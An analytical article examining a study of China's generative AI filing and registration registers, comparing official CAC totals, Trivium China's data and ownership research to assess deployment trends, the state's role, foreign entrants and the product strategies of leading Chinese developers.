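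The records also don't show how many people use each service. By December 2024, the 302 services then on the newer list had more than 600 million registered users, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). Each service takes up one row in the register, whether it has tens of millions of users or hardly any.

Later writers have sometimes overlooked these limits. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, a newsletter article based on Trivium's data, said that over half of the registered tools were "foundation models", the large general models on which developers build other products. Trivium's figure was for a much broader category it called "foundational", which combined general-purpose AI with every kind of audio and image tool, including apps that swap faces in photographs and algorithms that remove background noise from recordings.

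## How fast are models being built and put to use?

Qian finds that organisations deployed existing models in steadily growing numbers between 2023 and 2025. The number of newly developed models grew too, but not in a "skyrocketing surge". Qian adds that the filings understate how fast models were developed, because new versions of a model don't get their own records.

Qian describes these trends without monthly figures, so the best check is the CAC's running totals. The agency has published these about every two months since mid-2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The totals are grouped by legal procedure, not by Qian's categories. Filings correspond roughly to development and registrations to deployment, though some of Qian's deployments may need a full filing.

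| Date | Filings, total | Registrations, total | New filings since the row above | New registrations since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 | 238 (all of 2024) | 105 (all of 2024) |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 | 137 | 128 |
| 31 August 2025 | 538 | 263 | 99 | 30 |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 | 73 | 43 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | 137 | 129 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | 48 | 46 |
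| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | 72 | 49 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 120 | 68 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 124 | 133 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 133 | 224 |

Yearly filings look more like a surge than Qian's description suggests. The CAC had 64 filings at the end of 2023, as Cui reported. It added 238 in 2024, according to MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025), and MLex gives 446 for 2025.

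Part of the difference arises because Qian's data stop in November 2025. The total was 611 on 1 November, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025), and rose by 137 over the next two months, faster than in any other two-month period in the table. Qian's data probably miss most of that rise. The CAC completed about 31 filings a month in the ten months before it, up from 20 a month in 2024, which is a clear acceleration but too small to call "skyrocketing".

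Registrations tripled, from 105 in 2024 to 330 in 2025, which supports the finding that deployment was growing. "Steadily" fits less well. Local offices completed only 30 registrations in July and August 2025, going by the August totals in the *Economic Daily*'s *我国生成式人工智能用户规模超五亿人* (2025), and 129 in the last two months of the year. (For September and October, GMT8 Press reports 35 new registrations, but the totals before and after differ by 43.)

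Among the leading developers, Alibaba began launching generative AI services in 2022, and Z.ai and MiniMax filed models nearly a year before other start-ups. Qian also notes an influx of developers in mid-2023, which the article calls "possibly state-coordinated". But the CAC published its first deep synthesis list that June, and the Interim Measures took effect in August, so these companies may simply have been complying with new rules. Most of the other leading developers filed in the middle or second half of 2024.

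By 2025 the leading developers were filing fewer new models. Qian thinks they had established their main models and were now improving them, and that DeepSeek's success had shifted competition from quantity to quality. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the registers. Total filings still nearly doubled in 2025, so most of the growth probably came from less well-known organisations.

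### The months after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download, on 20 January 2025. Qian sees a jump in deployments about three months later and a jump in new models about six months later, and thinks both were reactions to R1, as companies rushed to add DeepSeek to their products while the market was excited about it and other developers to release competing models.

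Review takes two to three months for a deployment and two to five for a new model. Companies whose deployments cleared review in late April would therefore have applied between late January and late February, within about a month of R1's release. Developers whose models cleared review in late July would have applied between late February and late May, one to four months after the release.

A month is tight but feasible for a company that only has to connect its app to a model already on file and prepare the documents. DeepSeek was on file, as Xinhua reported that April. One to four months is long enough to fine-tune an open model but very short for training a new general-purpose model from scratch, and Qian points out that developers must finish a model before they submit it. If R1 did cause the summer's rise, most of the new models were probably adaptations of existing ones, or projects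 well under way in January that developers hurried to complete.

Some organisations moved quickly. By the end of March 2025, Peking University had deployed DeepSeek to support teaching and its Third Hospital had installed the model in several forms, according to the university's monthly IT bulletin. The registers leave out purely internal systems, so they probably understate the rush to use DeepSeek.

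The CAC's figures fit the account of deployment fairly well. Local offices completed 128 registrations in the first half of 2025, based on the June total that MLex reported, more than in all of 2024. In July and August they completed only 30. One would expect this rise and fall if many companies had hurried to use the same new model. The totals are too coarse to show whether the peak came in April, but Trivium's data suggest a cumulative total of about 159 registrations by that month, which would put more than half of the 128 in the second quarter.

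New filings also peaked six to seven months after R1's release, which matches Qian's timing. The CAC completed about 15 a month in the first quarter of 2025 and 31 a month in the second. According to Cui, a CAC official said on 30 July that the total had passed 490, so more than 50 were completed that month. The pace then fell to about 37 a month in September and October.

However, filings also seem to speed up late in the year and slow down early in the next. They had already sped up at the end of 2024, before R1 existed. The total rose from 188 that August to 302 in December, or nearly 30 a month, before the pace halved in the new year. A year later, filings fell from 137 in November and December to 48 in January and February.

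Provincial offices may clear their backlogs before the year ends. Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025) gave the total as "over 700" on 25 December, and by 31 December it was 748. The Lunar New Year holiday probably slows work soon afterwards. In 2026, filings rose from 24 a month in January and February to 62 a month in July and August, a pattern similar to that of 2025. DeepSeek's R1 was well over a year old by then, so part of the rise in the summer of 2025 would probably have happened without it. The 2025 rise was steeper, though, so DeepSeek may have had some effect.

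Other evidence suggests that rivals were racing to catch up. Xinhua's *China's AI firms roll out DeepSeek rivals in open-source drive* (2025) describes "a parade" of Chinese models given major updates in July 2025. But a developer that updates a model already on file usually makes no new filing, so these releases can't explain why filings rose that month. The evidence supports Qian's reading better for companies that used DeepSeek than for those that competed with it.

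### Why did registrations overtake filings?

Filings outnumbered registrations in every period in the table up to June 2026. The gap widened at first in 2026. Digital Policy Alert reported 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April, and TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 120 filings and 68 registrations for May and June.

Registrations then overtook filings, with 133 registrations and 124 filings in July and August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The gap widened in September and October, to 224 new registrations and 133 new filings, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

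Much of that autumn increase may come from Beijing's branch of the CAC, which announced 51 registrations on 18 September, according to Jiemian News' *北京市新增51款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The branch announced another 106 on 19 November, according to Yicai's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The national count stops at 31 October, but the CAC published it on 20 November, the day after Beijing's announcement, so it may include the second batch.

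If the national count includes the 106 Beijing registrations, Beijing contributed 157 of the 224 registrations and the rest of the country 67. That would be close to the earlier pace outside Beijing, which averaged about 62 registrations every two months from January to August. This average comes from subtracting Beijing's share from the national totals. Beijing had 147 registrations in early January, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), and 195 just before the September batch. If the national count leaves out the 106, there were 173 registrations outside Beijing, and the rise was broad and sudden. The figures for November and December should help settle whether the count includes them.

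Stricter enforcement fits the timing best. The CAC's campaign against unregistered apps and other misuse of AI began at the end of April 2026. If the review took two to three months, a company that hurried to register an app in May or June would have finished between July and September. The CAC also opened a channel for the public to report offenders. Xinhua reported that Beijing's office combined self-checks by platforms with regular patrols, automated screening and follow-up of tips, and took down some apps and accounts.

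Unregistered apps are also fairly easy for inspectors and app stores to spot, because the CAC requires every app already online to show which model it uses and the official number, either in a prominent place or on its product page. The rule predates the campaign, so it can't explain the rise by itself. If enforcement is the main cause, many of the new registrations are for apps that people were already using, and the rise reflects better compliance more than faster deployment.

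*Generative AI users in China reach 515m by June 2025* (Cao, 2025) reports that the number of users rose by 266 million in six months, more than doubling the total. But in the next four months, local offices completed only 73 registrations. The number of users can grow without new apps because millions more people can use the same few chatbots.

The number of registrations doesn't closely track business use either. At the start of 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government said the city's main AI companies had served more than 30,000 institutions and were handling 746 million calls to their models a day. The whole country had 435 registered applications at the time. Most of those institutions must have been using AI internally or in other ways that didn't lead to their own registrations. Growing use probably explains much of the long rise in registrations since 2024, but not why they suddenly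 doubled in the summer of 2026.

Local offices handle registrations, so they can increase the number of registrations by working faster or clearing a backlog. Beijing's batch of 106 may be an example. There is little sign that the rules became easier. The CAC described who must file or register in the same words in July and November, and its new combined filing system opened on 9 November, too late to affect the count for September and October.

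The local subsidies that Qian describes pay companies for filings, and some date from 2023. They would help explain a jump in registrations in 2026 only if cities had recently raised them or extended them to apps that use someone else's model.

### Did attention move to applications?

Qian expected competition over the most capable models to remain a priority in 2026, but thought developers, especially the big technology companies, might "increasingly focus on turning AI capabilities into useful applications". Figures for the first ten months of 2025 and 2026, which leave out the rush in November and December, give some support to this. New registrations rose from 201 to 520, a factor of about 2.6, while new filings rose from 309 to 497, a factor of 1.6.

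Applications grew faster than models, but developers kept filing new models. Some of the new filings were for new kinds of product. Of the 133 filings the Cyberspace Administration of China counted for September and October, three were for services that run on phones and one was for a service designed for human-like interaction.

Registrations are also an indirect test of Qian's prediction, because Qian was writing about the leading developers and any bank, shop or museum can register an app that calls a model on file. Such customers could account for almost all of the increase, even if Alibaba and ByteDance had not changed their own plans.

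## Who builds the models: private firms, the state or foreign companies?

Qian finds that private companies have led both development and deployment since 2023, with no sign of a reversal. The private companies in the filings and registrations include big names in AI, such as Alibaba, companies from other industries, such as the education firm TAL, and a few foreign companies, such as Tesla. State bodies, including regional government offices, became more active over the period but remained secondary.

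The state's apparent role in building models depends partly on which organisations count as state-owned. The state owns some outright, and many others have a state fund among their shareholders.

### What state bodies have filed

State-owned enterprises are the most active state bodies in the AIGC dataset. Qian counts three models from China Mobile and five from China Telecom, both major telecom operators, and seven from Inspur, an IT group. Universities, public research institutes, government offices and state media have also filed models.

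A few of these institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, build general-purpose models, but more build models for a single field. Tongji University's College of Civil Engineering developed CivilGPT for its own discipline. The information centre of Guangxi, a region on the border with Vietnam, built a China-ASEAN legal model to help with legal coordination and mutual recognition between China and ASEAN, the bloc of South-East Asian countries.

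State bodies that deploy someone else's model mostly use it to answer questions. The dataset includes five medical assistants from public hospitals and seven customer service assistants from state-controlled banks. Only three state-affiliated entries resemble AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. One is from Inspur, one was made for the World AI Conference, and one is from the carmaker Great Wall Motors. Qian concludes that, up to 2025, state actors were only "scratching the surface" of the digitalisation the central government had called for.

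The models from China Mobile, China Telecom and Inspur and the hospital and bank assistants make up 27 of the roughly 900 entries in the dataset, or about 3 per cent. The state's full share must be larger, since this count leaves out the universities, laboratories and government offices. The registers also omit internal systems, so the count of five medical assistants is a poor measure of how much AI public hospitals use.

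Qian also suggests that state institutions develop specialised AI in fields that private companies ignore. That is plausible for civil engineering and South-East Asian law but less convincing for medicine, where Trivium China found the most intense competition of any specialised field and records from Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and several other companies.

### Does the state account for 22 per cent?

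Trivium put a number on the state's share. In April 2025 it attributed about 834 of its 3,739 records, or 22 per cent, to state-affiliated organisations. An organisation qualified if it met at least one of six criteria:

- A national or local state-assets commission, the kind of office that manages state-owned companies, owns or controls it.
- Another state agency controls it, such as the Supreme People's Court or the Ministry of Public Security.
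- It is a research body that the state backs or controls, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- A university under a state agency has invested in it.
- A state-owned entity or state investment fund holds equity in it alongside private owners.
- It is affiliated with a state media organisation, such as the *People's Daily*.

The shared-equity criterion widens the group a lot because it sets no minimum stake. It covers both a ministry's own software company and a start-up in which a city's innovation fund bought 2 per cent. Trivium warns that in many cases the state's connection to a project is tangential, and that affiliation doesn't necessarily mean control. The clear cases of the three big telecom operators and the Chinese Academy of Sciences account for only about 115 of the 834 records. Trivium gives a single total for all six criteria, so we can't tell how many of the other 700 or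 so depend on a minor shareholding.

The definition of state affiliation can noticeably change the count in a small category, as Great Wall Motors shows. Qian notes that the state holds only about 8 per cent of its stock, but the company still appears in the discussion of state-affiliated deployments. It would belong there under Trivium's criteria but probably not under a test of control, and excluding it would reduce the number of agents from state bodies from three to two.

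Trivium counts Huawei and ByteDance as private but expects many readers to disagree. Together they had 30 records, so counting them as state-affiliated would raise the state's share only from 22.3 to 23.1 per cent. Trivium's table of large technology firms lists 20 groups, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek, with 341 records between them. Counting them all as state-affiliated would raise the share to 31 per cent at most.

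The claim that private companies lead depends more on these choices than the share of records suggests. All nine leading developers that Qian discusses are among those 20 groups. They have few records but build most of the models relevant to the argument about an AI race. Anyone who regards Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek as arms of the state would reject Qian's conclusion, however many records small private firms have for customer service bots.

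The state's share also varies by region. State-funded projects sometimes make up more than half of the records in regions that have few, such as Inner Mongolia (three of five) and Jilin (four of seven). Trivium thinks that in less developed regions, only government-affiliated bodies have both the money and a political reason to take on such a project.

### State money behind private start-ups

A criterion based on shareholdings is hard to apply because state money can reach a company through several layers of funds. *Built and Owned* (2026), by the business-data firm WireScreen, traces the owners of the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Z.ai. It calculates "look-through" stakes. If a fund owns 10 per cent of a start-up and a city's finance bureau owns 30 per cent of the fund, the bureau has a look-through stake of 3 per cent in the start-up.

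Moonshot's Beijing company has 13 direct shareholders, and none of them is a government body. When WireScreen traced the owners of each shareholder, it found 18 government bodies with a combined 18.1 per cent. The national pension fund has the largest stake, at 7.4 per cent, and a district office has the smallest, at 0.1 per cent. Government bodies hold 4.9 per cent of Z.ai, and Tsinghua University, where the company originated, holds another 3.5 per cent. The government stake in DeepSeek is 0.28 per cent, held through a national AI fund. The Shanghai government's investment vehicles joined a StepFun funding round in January 2026.

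Under a literal reading of the shared-equity criterion, four of these five start-ups would now be state-affiliated. But the same investigation found that Moonshot's founder still holds 51.8 per cent of its Beijing company, and DeepSeek's founder 81.6 per cent of its Hangzhou company. A definition that groups these companies with China Mobile is too broad to show who leads the industry.

These figures don't prove that Trivium misclassified the companies. WireScreen traced the holdings in August 2026, 16 months after Trivium's count, and outside investors seem to have joined DeepSeek only in June 2026. The percentages, except MiniMax's, cover only the operating company in mainland China. Some of these start-ups were set up with a parent company abroad, whose shareholders don't appear in Chinese filings.

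### Why does China Mobile have 3 models in one count and 41 records in another?

The two studies give very different impressions of the same state-owned groups:

| Group | Models, Qian (to November 2025) | Records, Trivium (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 3 | 41 |
| China Telecom | 5 | 38 |
| Inspur | 7 | 28 |

The most likely explanation for the gap is that Qian counts models on the newer register, while Trivium counts records in both. China Mobile has many small products that would fit the older register, such as ringtone generators, voiceprint recognition, code generators and assistants for homes and cars. Growth can't explain the gap, because the earlier figures are the larger ones.

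China Mobile would rank third among the country's technology groups by Trivium's count, behind Alibaba and Tencent and well ahead of Baidu, but it is a minor developer by Qian's. Qian's count is the better guide to who builds models, while Trivium's is better for identifying who has offered generative products to the public.

Trivium's telecom figures also contain an error. It gives China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom 75 records in total, but its separate figures of 41, 38 and 6 add up to 85. The article doesn't show which number is wrong. Even if the whole error is in China Mobile's figure, the company would still have 31 records, about ten times Qian's count. The error changes the state's share of all records by about a quarter of a percentage point.

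### Who does the engineering for state-owned firms?

A state-owned company's own engineers may not have built the model recorded under its name. Trivium looked into several models from companies owned by the central government and found that only China Mobile's seemed to come from true in-house innovation.

PetroChina's Kunlun model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training. According to state media, the oil company developed it with help from China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek, which is known for speech recognition. The dairy group Mengniu says it worked with technology partners on its nutrition chatbot, MengniuGPT. Soon after DeepSeek's release, State Grid announced that it would use DeepSeek to improve its Guangming model through distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Trivium takes this as a sign that Guangming was weaker than DeepSeek.

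Not all of these partners are private, since China Mobile, which helped PetroChina, is state-owned. Most of the evidence comes from press releases and state media, which may exaggerate or play down a partner's role. But it makes sense for an oil company to buy expertise in AI, much as it buys its computers.

State-owned companies can contribute money, specialised data and a place to test AI. For example, a company under the civil aviation authority trained its 30-billion-parameter Qianran model on data the authority had collected. Passengers can ask it about fares and routes, and airports can use it to predict crowding. Trivium describes state-owned enterprises as testing grounds for industrial AI, which is close to the role officials want them to play. In February 2026 the head of the central state-assets commission said these companies should provide computing infrastructure and promote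 AI across sectors, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026).

China Mobile is an exception among these companies. Its Jiutian was the first general-purpose foundation model from an enterprise under the central government, and the company has built other products on its own models.

State laboratories are a more serious exception to the idea that the state only fills gaps. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates had at least 30 records in April 2025, many for ambitious projects. In 2022 the academy launched a research institute to build Zidong Taichu, a planned foundation model with a trillion parameters and low power consumption. Zhongke Wenge, a company the academy incubated, has a 300-billion-parameter model called Yayi, supposedly built entirely on Chinese technology. Pengcheng National Laboratory's PengCheng Mind has 200 billion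 parameters. Trivium says these laboratories "most certainly are" working at the cutting edge.

Parameter counts show ambition and expense more than quality, and neither Trivium nor Qian tests how well the models work. Still, Qian concludes that state bodies mostly fill gaps in infrastructure and applications instead of competing at the frontier, and this description fits state-owned companies better than state laboratories. Some of the academy's projects also serve the government directly. Its Institute of Automation has a joint venture with the *People's Daily*, whose Baize model searches text, video and audio for uses including censorship and fraud detection.

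### Foreign companies

Few foreign companies appear in the registers. In April 2025 Trivium identified 13 foreign multinationals with 19 records between them, or 0.5 per cent of the total. Canva, the Australian design company, had five. Amazon and Samsung had two each, and ten others, including IKEA, HP and the health company Haleon, had one each. Trivium did not look closely at who owned each filer, so it may have missed joint ventures. It was also unsure about Grammarly, which seemed to have a record through a local consultancy.

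Among the foreign companies, only Canva had a record for a tool aimed at other businesses. The rest used AI to support products they already sold in China. HP, for instance, registered the assistant for its computers. Trivium concludes that these companies were competing in markets where customers had come to expect generative AI, not in generative AI itself. It blames the lack of foreign developers on Beijing's technical and regulatory barriers and on political risks in their home countries.

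All 19 official numbers use the format of the older algorithm registry, so as far as Trivium could tell, no foreign multinational had yet reached the newer list. That changed later in 2025. Qian found Tesla in the AIGC dataset, and in November Mercedes-Benz completed a filing for its in-car assistant. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) calls the assistant the first large model from a foreign company to win approval in Beijing, and one of the first in China. The assistant uses Skylark, a model from ByteDance's Douyin, to hold conversations, give directions and control cabin functions.

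Apple's filing attracted much more attention. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, had been unavailable on iPhones in mainland China, where ChatGPT is also unavailable. 快科技's *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (2026) reports that Apple completed the filing on 8 July 2026. The filing number contains the date 16 June 2025. If that is when Apple applied, the process took almost 13 months instead of the usual two to five.

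Apple's July filing covered only phones. On 9 November Shanghai's internet regulator announced that the filing now also covered tablets and laptops, according to 凤凰网科技's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案 国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). The organisation on file is Apple Technology Development (Shanghai). Some features had opened to testers on 4 November, and Apple planned a full release in December.

Several companies contributed to the service behind that one name. Alibaba says its Qwen model will handle text, images and content generation for Chinese users through Siri and other Apple tools. Baidu was also due to supply technology. AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026) cites three people familiar with the matter, who said in August that Apple had trained its own language model for China with Alibaba's support. Neither company commented, and it was unclear how Apple's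 model would work alongside the Chinese ones.

Apple's full filing fits that report, since an app that only calls Qwen would normally need just a registration. But running Qwen independently may also require a filing, so the filing doesn't prove the report. If the report is right, Apple would be the first foreign company approved to offer its own model in China, according to AsiaOne. Mercedes-Benz got approval earlier, but for an assistant that relies on ByteDance's technology.

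Apple's filing is commercially important but barely affects the statistics, because it is one of 1,245 that the CAC had counted by the end of October 2026.

### Does the owner direct the work?

The organisation named in a record is responsible to the CAC for the service, but it may not have built the model or decided what it should do. Apple, Mercedes-Benz and PetroChina all relied on other companies' technology. In Ningxia, a small region in the north-west, a private company registered the Xiyan model, which Trivium found to be a civil service chatbot that lets residents look up their social security and housing fund details. The government, as the customer, presumably had a large say in what the chatbot does, but a count by ownership classes it as private.

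It is harder to tell who directs a company's work in general. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, the legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) examined company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, with case studies that included Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and iFlytek. They found that the state typically holds a minority stake in private AI companies. It influences strategic decisions through board seats and preferred shares, which carry special rights, while private managers, often the founders, run the business day to day.

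On this account, a small holding can give the state more influence than its size suggests, but far less than control. For example, WireScreen says that under the reported terms of DeepSeek's June 2026 funding round, the national AI fund's 0.28 per cent is the only outside stake with a vote. Investors such as Tencent accepted shares without one, and the founder still controls the company. Voting rights can also favour founders, as at MiniMax, where the founder's vehicles own less than a quarter of the shares but control the company.

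The evidence on ownership therefore supports Qian's view that private companies run most of the leading developers, even where the state has invested in them. It is less informative about how freely they run them, because the state also influences companies as a regulator, a source of subsidies and a customer, roles that don't require it to own shares. Cheng and Lim relied on public information and don't claim to have captured every channel of influence, so they could easily have missed informal pressure on a founder who holds most of the votes.

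## What are China's leading developers building?

Qian found from deep synthesis records that most of the companies building China's most capable models had filed for a range of products, such as shopping assistants, office tools and video generators. Only DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on large general-purpose text models. The founders of both have spoken publicly of AGI as a long-term goal, but Qian considers this a minority position. In Qian's account, most leading developers care more about building things they can deploy and sell than about having the most capable model.

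There is good evidence that the companies' products differ this widely, but it is much harder to show that companies with many products are less interested in frontier AI.

### Four platforms with customers already

Alibaba has the widest range, with filings in general technology, business software, commerce and media. The company, which owns the shopping site Taobao, gives priority to online retail. Trivium China lists a customer service chatbot for its shopping site Tmall, a large model for its logistics arm Cainiao, and an assistant for restaurants that sell through its food delivery app Ele.me.

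Tencent runs video streaming services and popular games, and its filings lean towards entertainment. ByteDance has added AI to its short-video app, Douyin, and its workplace software, Lark. Baidu's filings also cover several sectors, and all four companies have at least one for office or business tools. Some products are standalone, such as ByteDance's Doubao chatbot and Alibaba's Quark browser, but Qian finds that Alibaba and ByteDance in particular build AI for platforms and customers they already have. This makes commercial sense because a company that adds AI to an app people use every day doesn't have to find new users.

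Job advertisements offer an independent check. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examined openings at six developers and noted which of eight areas each was hiring for. The areas were coding, role-play companions, robotics, science, cars, image and video generation, speech, and wearable devices.

| Company | Records (Trivium China, April 2025) | Areas with openings (Wu and colleagues, June 2026) |
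|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 2: coding, role-play |
| Moonshot | 3 | 3: coding, images and video, speech |
| MiniMax | 5 | 4: role-play, science, images and video, speech |
| Z.ai | 14 | 6: all except cars and wearables |
| ByteDance | 20 | 7: all except cars |
| Alibaba | 66 | 8: all |

The companies rank in the same order in both columns, which suggests that the number of records is a fair guide to how widely a developer spreads its work. Company size explains part of the match, since large companies advertise more jobs of every kind and DeepSeek had only 47 openings in total. Wu and colleagues think the platforms can afford larger, riskier research projects and already have a foothold in the supply chains for physical products, while start-ups have to concentrate on software.

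### Why all four platforms offer virtual humans

A virtual human (数字人) is a computer-generated person who talks and moves on screen. A shop supplies a script, and the software turns it into speech and fits a presenter's lips and gestures to the words. The obvious market is livestream shopping, where a host shows products for hours and answers viewers' questions, and a virtual host can work through the night.

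Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent have all filed such tools, and Qian takes this as a sign that they see livestreaming as a large commercial opportunity. The same technology can also be used to create AI companions and help people with disabilities.

Chinese customers' spending gives this reading some support. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Graylin came away thinking that text models and general assistants earn little in China, while consumers and businesses do pay for video generation.

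The register may also make virtual humans look more important than they are. Regulators wrote the deep synthesis rules with artificial faces and voices in mind, so these products clearly have to file. A virtual presenter that combines a speech generator, an animated face and a text model may need more than one record.

### What the start-ups sell

Qian finds that start-ups, which have no shopping site or video app to improve, concentrate on general models or on a single field such as healthcare or finance. Among start-ups, MiniMax and Z.ai have the most deep synthesis records for general technology. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they have to publish accounts, which contain much more information about their businesses than the filings do.

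MiniMax mostly sells to consumers. Its products include Talkie, an app for chatting with AI companions, and Hailuo, which generates video. It has also announced a partnership with Zhiyuan Robotics to build robots that hold conversations. Z.ai has worked mainly for institutions. In 2025 it joined a city-owned investment group in Hangzhou to build models for public transport, flood control and the upkeep of roads and bridges, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, an account of research by the institute Epoch AI.

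01.AI began with consumer products, but since early 2025 it has built workflows for other companies, mainly with DeepSeek's models. Including it in Qian's group of frontier developers therefore makes the group more varied but adds little evidence about how frontier companies behave. Caixin Global (2025) reported in December that several of China's best-known AI start-ups had stopped competing to build foundation models.

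Selling access to a text model earns little, which is one reason for developers to look for other products. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) reports that a price war DeepSeek started in 2024 cut the price of access by 92 per cent and forced Z.ai and MiniMax to change their business models before they went public. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so any cloud company can run the model and undercut its developer. 张 reports an Epoch AI estimate that only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

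### An even split that the accounts don't support

Qian finds that almost all the leading developers split their filings fairly evenly between business and consumer products, even though the register leaves out business systems built for a single client.

The companies' financial accounts show a much sharper division. About 70 per cent of MiniMax's revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from individual consumers. Z.ai, by contrast, earned 73.7 per cent of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own computers.

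The filing rules probably explain the contrast. A company must file the same model separately for each role, so its records can look balanced even if nearly all its revenue comes from one role.

The register also leaves out sales abroad, so a study of domestic filings doesn't cover most of MiniMax's business. Wu and colleagues found that MiniMax earned 73 per cent of its 2025 revenue outside China, compared with 9.8 per cent for Z.ai.

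### Why Trivium saw a contest over core technology

Trivium China had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same register. It gave each of its 3,739 records from April 2025 a single sector:

| Sector | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Multimedia and creative audio-visual tools | 1,114 | 30% |
| General-purpose AI | 939 | 25% |
| Education | 222 | 6% |
| Health and medicine | 203 | 5% |
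| E-commerce | 151 | 4% |
| Office productivity | 139 | 4% |
| Finance | 132 | 4% |
| 18 other sectors | 839 | 22% |

The first two rows add up to 2,053 records, or 55 per cent (Trivium gives 54). Trivium treated both as foundational technology and concluded that companies were still competing over the core of generative AI and had expanded little into particular industries. Most of the big technology firms seemed to be building their own language models, image generators and speech tools instead of using a competitor's. Trivium suspected they were afraid to depend on a rival for something so important.

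Among the specialised sectors, education had the most records and health had the most large companies competing. Trivium links the education figure to a 2021 policy that wiped out much of China's private tutoring business. Companies such as TAL seem to have returned as makers of AI teaching tools, some of them for English practice. Other fields had very few records, such as agriculture with 11 and pets with 10.

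Qian and Trivium differ partly because Qian examined a handful of leading developers, while Trivium's percentages cover every organisation in the register, including makers of obscure photo apps. But the main difference is in how they treat sound and pictures. Trivium's table puts Alibaba's algorithm for dance videos under multimedia, so it counts towards the contest over core technology. Qian treats a video generator as an example of companies branching out from general text models. More than a thousand records can support either conclusion, depending on how they are classified.

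Without the multimedia tools, only a quarter of the records are for general-purpose AI, which looks much closer to the diversified market Qian describes. The 971 records that mention a "large model" are also weak evidence for Trivium's case, since Trivium guessed that most were light adaptations of other companies' models. But neither classification shows how ambitious a product is. A record for an image generator could be for a serious research project or a simple photo filter.

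Trivium may also have overstated how reluctant companies are to use a rival's model. Z.ai said in its annual results that nine of China's ten largest internet companies had "deeply integrated" its GLM models, according to MBI Deep Dives' *AI Economics in the East*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had added GLM-5 within a day of its release. But they may only be offering GLM on their cloud services alongside their own models, which all three continue to build.

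In 2023, Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, called this duplication a waste of resources and said that China needed a million AI applications but not a hundred large models. Baidu already had a large model, so Li had something to gain from a smaller field. But Trivium also thought the problem had grown worse by 2025, and expected a few winners to emerge and competition to move to applications.

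That had only partly happened by late 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that more than 100 models were on show at the Shanghai conference in 2025 and far fewer a year later. But in October, Osawa's article *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* described three big companies from other industries building language models from scratch, as if Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash had decided to take on OpenAI. The three appear to be the games company miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan. Weaker developers seem to be dropping out while rich newcomers take their place.

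### Can a company with many products still be racing?

Qian goes beyond describing the variety and calls it a strategy "optimized for deployment and integration rather than frontier capability racing". But a developer can do both, and because updates rarely need a filing, the register doesn't show which one it favors. Alibaba's records would look the same whether it put most of its computing power into the next version of Qwen or into tools for shopkeepers.

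Evidence from outside the register suggests that several of the diversified companies were competing near the frontier while Qian was collecting data. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. On 4 December 2025, the best models from Alibaba, Baidu, Z.ai and Moonshot were close enough to those of the leading American companies that the ranking listed them all as tied for first. Of these four Chinese companies, only Moonshot belongs to Qian's text-focused minority. Developers can game such rankings, so the tie doesn't prove that the models were equally capable. But a company would be unlikely to rank that high if it had stopped trying to build a leading general model.

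Meinhardt and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for why the filings differ. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have limited computing power and put it into one flagship model at a time. Alibaba has its own cloud business and can maintain a family of text, image and sound models in different sizes. On this view, the range of products depends more on a company's resources than on how much it cares about the frontier.

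For some developers, work on images, video and sound is part of the same path as scaling up language models, though Qian treats it as a sign that companies are taking other paths. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is moving towards multimodal models, which handle several kinds of material, because it regards them as a prerequisite for AGI. Its V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, can interpret images, as Franzen describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (2026). China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash outscored two American models, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Opus 5 from Anthropic, in some tests.

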